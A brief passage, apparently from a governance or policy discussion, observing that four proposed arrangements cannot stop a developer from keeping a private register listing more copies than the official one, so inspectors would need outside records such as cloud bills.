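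None of the four arrangements would stop a developer from keeping a private register that lists more copies than the official one, so inspectors would still need outside records such as cloud bills.
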